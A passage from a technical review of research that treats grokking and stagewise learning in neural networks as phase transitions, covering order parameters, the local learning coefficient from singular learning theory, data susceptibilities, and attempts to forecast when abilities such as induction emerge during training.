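Here m is the order parameter and the angle brackets are averages. In a large magnet, U is 0 well above the critical temperature, where m follows a bell curve around zero, and 2/3 well below it, where m stays close to one of two opposite values. U changes between 0 and 2/3 more sharply in larger magnets, and the curves for different sizes cross near the critical temperature. Bi and colleagues averaged over seeds, and their curves crossed at a data fraction of about 0.39. A second sweep, with six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions, moved the estimate to 0.418 and reduced the spread of the crossings from 0.057 to 0.019.

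Bi and colleagues also tested whether the change was a crossover rather than a continuous phase transition. The peak in the order parameter's fluctuations keeps growing with size at a continuous transition but levels off at a crossover. They fitted the peak heights with a power of p and with a leveling curve, a constant times 1 − e^(−bp). The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a curve fits and penalizes extra parameters, favored the power law by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. If each prime counts as one data point, the leveling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and about 16 times in the second.

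This is much better evidence than a steep curve from one network, but the comparison includes only one kind of crossover. The leveling curve can grow at most in proportion to p. If the real peak grows faster than that for a while and flattens beyond p = 397, the power law would fit better even though the change is a crossover.

The fluctuations also differ from those in physics. In equilibrium, one can calculate a magnet's susceptibility from its own fluctuations. Bi and colleagues measured the variation between separately trained networks, which depends on how sensitive training is to the initial weights. No theorem connects this variation to a susceptibility. They also used one split of the data for each combination of prime and fraction, so an unusual split would affect all 50 seeds.

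The choice of five directions also matters, because the Binder cumulant depends on where the zero of m lies. Symmetry fixes the zero for a magnet, but the zero of the contrast shifts with the number of directions counted. Using three directions led to the same conclusion as using five, while using ten weakened the result.

Treating p as the system size is the hardest choice to justify, because the task grows with p while the network stays the same. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied idealized networks that fit the training data with the smallest possible weights and whose width grows with the task. They proved that, for modular addition, any fixed fraction of the pairs, however small, is enough for near-perfect generalization once p is large enough. The threshold in such networks would therefore drift toward zero instead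 of settling near 0.4. Bi and colleagues found no significant drift, but their networks had a fixed width and p varied less than eightfold. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues generalized from a fraction of 0.3, less than 0.4, at p = 113. The value of 0.4 therefore seems to depend on the network and its training as well as the task.

Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition unresolved. At the two largest primes, the Binder cumulant dipped below zero, which suggests a first-order transition. But they would expect a first-order transition to split the runs near the threshold into two groups, and the distribution of the contrast across seeds had only one peak.

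### Two valleys and a barrier

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a first-order transition from theory. In one of its examples, a student network learns from a teacher whose output is a linear function of the input plus a cubic correction. The order parameter is the overlap between a single neuron's input weights and the teacher's weights. At first there is one valley, at zero overlap. When the amount of data rises or the training noise falls past a critical value, valleys near +1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero.

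Neurons that align with the teacher reduce the remaining error, which lowers the benefit of aligning more of them. Over a range of settings, some neurons therefore stay in the old valley while others occupy the new ones. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks at several scales and found that the onset of cubic learning was sharper at larger scales, as the theory predicts.

This theory meets the conditions for an order parameter better than the others, but it covers only part of grokking. It describes networks that have settled, and one of its approximations removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. The theory puts the two states in different neurons of the same network, so the single hump that Bi and colleagues saw across seeds is weak evidence against it.

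*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that the delay occurs because a network gets stuck in a metastable state, like the trapped perceptron students, until random noise in training carries it over a barrier. The noise comes from computing each training step on a small batch of examples, and its strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The theory of thermal escape then predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time rises linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate.

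They tested this in three-layer linear networks with two features to learn. They first used strong weight decay to push a network into a state that had only one of the features, and then weakened the weight decay. The network stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs before it suddenly learned the second feature. Across five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, the waiting times followed the predicted line closely (R² = 0.991). In another run, with only 25 training examples, a trapped network's test error stayed well above its training error and then fell abruptly after about 1,500 epochs.

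According to the paper's loss formula, the two states have equal loss at a weight-decay strength of about 0.295. The main experiment used 0.32, where the state with one feature has slightly lower loss, so the networks were apparently not escaping to the state with the lowest loss. The run with 25 examples used much weaker weight decay and doesn't have this problem.

The experiments show that trapping can produce a long delay, but Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put the networks in the trap. Networks with ordinary random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Batch noise can't explain the grokking that Nanda and colleagues studied, because they computed every step on the full training set. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

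A network can also stay on a plateau for a long time without a barrier holding it there. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) attributes the plateau to a saddle, a flat point in the loss landscape that has a way down, so a network can leave it slowly without noise. In 15 grokking runs, the condition for learning the structure was met within the first 34 to 60 steps, but the proposed order parameter stayed tiny for thousands more steps.

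### Other proposed order parameters

Chen, Wang and colleagues propose the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026). In 30 runs on addition modulo 97, the variance of this sum across runs peaked at epoch 118, shortly before test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. They note that, unlike magnetization, the sum is nonzero on both sides of the transition, and that separate training runs do not form a thermal ensemble.

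An intervention on the weight norm (the square root of that sum) makes this proposal less plausible. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that freely trained networks grok at a nearly constant norm. But when they held the norm at other values throughout training, the networks still grokked. The delay grew exponentially with the norm, and by their fit a 10% higher norm roughly doubles it. The norm thus controls how quickly networks grok, at least in those without layer normalization, a common rescaling step that changes the effect.

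*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) uses a quantity that describes how far simulated disturbances spread through a network's gradients. It fell from about 1.12 to 0.92 when networks grokked modular addition. In networks learning XOR, a logic function with four possible inputs, it rose through 1 instead. But the XOR networks trained on all four inputs, so they had no unseen cases to generalize to. The quantity also comes from comparing networks of several widths, so a single network doesn't have its own value.

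*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) used a tool from the physics of disordered magnets to measure how similar independently trained networks are to one another before and after grokking. It found no evidence of the change in the distribution of similarities that the physical theory predicts, though only one configuration was suitable for the comparison.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a progress measure that doesn't depend on the task. They measured synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly but not separately. Synergy peaked early in networks that later grokked and was lower in networks with too much weight decay to grok. They tested one small architecture with five seeds per setting, and they call the finding preliminary.

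## Can one measure find transitions without knowing the task, and warn of them?

Nanda and colleagues could follow the build-up to grokking only because they knew which five frequencies to look for. A measure that works for any network would let researchers look for transitions before they understand what the network is learning. The leading candidate comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, including neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Researchers in developmental interpretability use the theory to study how structures form inside a network as it trains.

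### The local learning coefficient

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted one of Watanabe's quantities to describe a single trained network. Around a minimum of the loss, there is a set of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

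Two networks with a single weight w show how it works:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε while w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, it stays below ε while w is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The second valley is more degenerate, meaning that its weight can change more with little effect on the loss. If the data determine all d weights of a network, its LLC is d/2. Any freedom left in the weights lowers the LLC, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to it. The LLC therefore measures complexity better than the number of weights does.

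Watanabe's formula gives the free energy of a valley with n training examples:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the average loss per example at the bottom of the valley. As with the perceptron, one term favors accuracy and the other favors solutions that many weight settings share. More data make accuracy matter more, because n grows faster than ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.05 lower than another but an LLC 15 higher. A Bayesian learner, which weights every parameter setting by how well it explains the data, favors the more complex solution once 0.05n is greater than 15 ln n, which happens at about n = 2,300. The odds go from 100 to 1 against that solution to 100 to 1 in its favor within about 210 examples, or 9% of the number needed to reach the switch. With an LLC difference of 150, the switch would come at about 31,000 examples, and the same change in odds would take only 0.7% of that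 number. This is a first-order transition, and it sharpens as the difference in complexity grows. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can move the switch. In the first example, a constant difference of 5 in free energy would move it by about 115 examples.

Nobody can count the low-loss settings of a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. They start from a saved checkpoint and take small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights nearby. The estimate is the average rise in loss above the checkpoint, divided by the noise strength T, which they set to ln n/n. This works because the noise raises the average loss by T/2 in the w² valley and by T/4 in the w⁴ valley, so dividing by T gives their LLCs, 1/2 and 1/4.

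The LLC is more of a diagnostic than an order parameter. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, treats an order parameter as the average of some quantity over the weight settings that a Bayesian learner favors. For a mixture of two bell curves centered at μ and −μ, for example, the order parameter is the size of μ, which is zero when the curves merge. The learning coefficient instead determines how the free energy grows with the amount of data. It need not be zero in any phase, and two solutions with different structures can have the same value. A change in the LLC is a sign that something in the network has changed, but researchers still have to find out what changed.

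### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two networks. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression. It had to infer a hidden linear rule from the examples in each input sequence to predict the last output.

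They placed a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly flattened, and then looked for changes in each stage. For the language model they found these:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens, with the help of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
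| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the induction circuit |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The regression model first learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to infer the rule. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalization layer fell to zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the model's last stage either.

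Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages. In the regression model, the LLC revealed boundaries that more common measures of curvature did not. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and a network learns something in most long stretches of training, so they would have found some matches even with arbitrary boundaries. They also did not show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and they call their evidence preliminary.

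Some of the stages don't fit the simple theory. The LLC fell while the language model was forming its previous-token heads, and also in the later stages of the regression model. In Watanabe's formula, a solution with lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy at every n, so a Bayesian learner would prefer it from the start. The formula's first two terms therefore can't explain why a network would switch to it late. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapsing normalization weights explain part of the fall in the regression model, since many parameters no longer affect the output. They leave a full explanation as an open problem.

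The LLC is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway and report that it gives stable values if the pull toward the checkpoint is strong enough.

### Does gradient descent follow the free energy?

The free energy describes a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples, whereas gradient descent moves a single set of weights step by step. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use singular learning theory throughout but call the correspondence between Bayesian learning and gradient descent "a hypothesis rather than a theorem."

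Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues more broadly that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well. The LLC depends on how a model represents a function as well as on the function itself. Skalse constructed a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which a curve that looks like an implausible guess counts as simpler than a plain one. In the comments, a defender of the theory agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize. Another commenter thought that the difference between Bayesian sampling and gradient descent matters much more than many people realize, because networks sometimes memorize modular addition when they could generalize. Skalse accepted that the polynomial example was pathological and expected the theory to be useful for studying phase transitions and training dynamics. The objection therefore does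 little to weaken the case for using the LLC to detect transitions, but the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent does matter for that use.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared transitions in Bayesian inference and gradient descent, using a tiny autoencoder that must represent several features in fewer dimensions. The network arranges the features in geometric shapes and switches suddenly from one shape to another. According to Hoogland and colleagues, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent made such rapid changes, and the estimated LLC jumped with them. With six features in two dimensions, every transition seen in training lowered the loss and raised the LLC. If the constant terms are ignored, this trade-off makes a Bayesian learner switch at some positive n. The agreement is encouraging,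 but it concerns which transitions occur, not the training step at which a network will make them.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict when transitions would occur, with mixed results. In 168 networks that grokked addition modulo 53, the time to generalize was weakly related to the change in free energy, in the expected direction. In 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. These tests are not decisive either way, because in theories of thermal escape the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier, while Lakkapragada used the difference in free energy between the starting and final states.

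The same paper checked the estimator on models with a known LLC. For linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve but were somewhat low. For polynomials with inputs restricted to a short interval, they were also too low. A likely reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so many coefficients barely affect the loss at the scale the sampler explores. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to degeneracy created by restricting the inputs, but that can't be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

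This problem also arises in real networks, according to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay that is otherwise sympathetic to this research. Watanabe's formula holds as n goes to infinity with the network fixed, and the amount of data needed could in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A small extra term in the loss can also remove exact degeneracy. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², the true LLC is 1/2, but an estimate made at loss differences well above two in a million would be close to 1/4, because the valley still looks like w⁴ there. The essay therefore recommends treating the estimates as thermodynamic measurements, similar to a heat capacity, which can be informative even where the singular theory doesn't apply. This also seems the safest way to read the results of Hoogland and colleagues, since their stages depend on how the estimate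 changes and not on its exact value.

### Susceptibilities to training data

A magnet's fluctuations reveal its susceptibility, and Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the same principle to training data. Their equivalent of the magnetic field is a small change in the mix of training text, such as a little more computer code. Their formula for the response of one component, such as an attention head, is

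χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

They sample weight settings near a checkpoint, as when estimating the LLC. For each sample, φ is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary, and ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original mix. The covariance measures how the two fluctuate together, so the researchers don't have to retrain the network on the new mix.

One can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token in its context. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, these values separated the induction circuit from the other heads without prior information about which heads belonged to it. The signal was small, however. In each layer, one pattern shared across heads accounted for at least 95% of the variation,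 and the next for less than 2%.

Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, then retrained the model with those tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four runs for each weight. Induction heads hardly formed when the weight was zero, and they formed earlier and became stronger when it was two or four. A circuit unsurprisingly fails to form without the examples that reward it, but the experiment confirms that the tokens chosen using susceptibilities were the right ones.

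Their second experiment tested the LLC itself. They trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses on data that also fit a simpler counting rule, that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy favors the one with the lower LLC. Adding sequences that were almost nested raised the LLC of the nested solution, and all 100 retrained networks then learned the counting rule. The researchers expected another set of sequences to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, it lowered the LLC of both solutions, but more for the nested one, and more networks learned nesting. Both shifts in what the networks learned were in the direction predicted from the free energy, but the researchers had correctly predicted only one of the LLC changes. The added sequences might also have influenced training in ways unrelated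 to the LLC.

### At a billion parameters

Other researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested what such measurements mean, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They first identified, using interventions alone, a circuit of 26 components that matches closing brackets to opening ones. They then compared two quantities for all 144 of the model's attention heads and feedforward layers: the average curvature of the loss as a component's weights vary, and how much the predictions changed when they removed the component.

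Changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after controlling for overall loss, weight scale and training step. But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Comparing each component's curvature with the model's typical removal effect, instead of the component's own, still gave 0.50. Another measure, closer to the LLC, counts the directions in which a component's weights are constrained. It was more specific to individual components, but its correlation with removal effects was only 0.09 for components in the bracket circuit, compared with 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, so the count hardly changes.

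They also found that the usual sampler, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the checkpoint. A pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this left the samples with almost no information about the loss. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore not measure local degeneracy. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only samples that preserved the predictions. The study can't show whether these measures detect sudden changes at this scale, because Pythia-1B learned bracket matching gradually and only in part.

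### Warning before an ability appears

Detecting a transition in saved checkpoints is easier than predicting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC) as "largely retrospective," since researchers match its changes to known events after training. According to the review, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

Advance warning matters most for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can test a model during training, but if an ability can appear after a little more training, passing those tests is weak evidence that the finished model will lack it. Extrapolating from smaller models has the same weakness. The review describes one partial success, in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained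 with up to four times as much compute.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe, an independent author, made forecasts within single training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm was the formation of a previous-token head, the known precursor of induction. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the runs formed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977).

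A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was essentially detecting the change as it happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a signal gives useful warning. Howe used the precursor to forecast a 300-step window, and induction appeared within it in all 15 held-out runs. The same rule, fixed in advance, succeeded in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different language.

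The forecast starts from the kind of copying head that Lavie and colleagues analyzed, so it doesn't contradict their claim that copying itself has no precursor. However, Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads of the future induction circuit in their language model began to work together before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably.

Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which attending to the previous token is useful whether or not the model learns induction. The precursor gave false alarms in all 10 runs where Howe had made induction impossible. Requiring some early copying behavior as well as the precursor removed all 10 false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the runs where the model learned induction.

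The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. In a new test, induction fell inside this window in all five runs. But for an alarm at step 5,500, the window is almost 1,400 steps wide, which makes it much easier to hit than the original one.

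A signal that needed no knowledge of the task did worse. Howe tried a probe that used no labels on grokking networks, and it first seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. But in a confirmation test, it raised alarms in networks that never generalized, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's own interventions in training.

The successful forecasts cover one ability in small models, and researchers already knew its precursor. Howe points out that most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and that a lab trains its largest model only once, without comparison runs in which the ability can't develop. Howe recommends that labs create such runs, for example by removing the training data an ability depends on, to measure how often false alarms occur.
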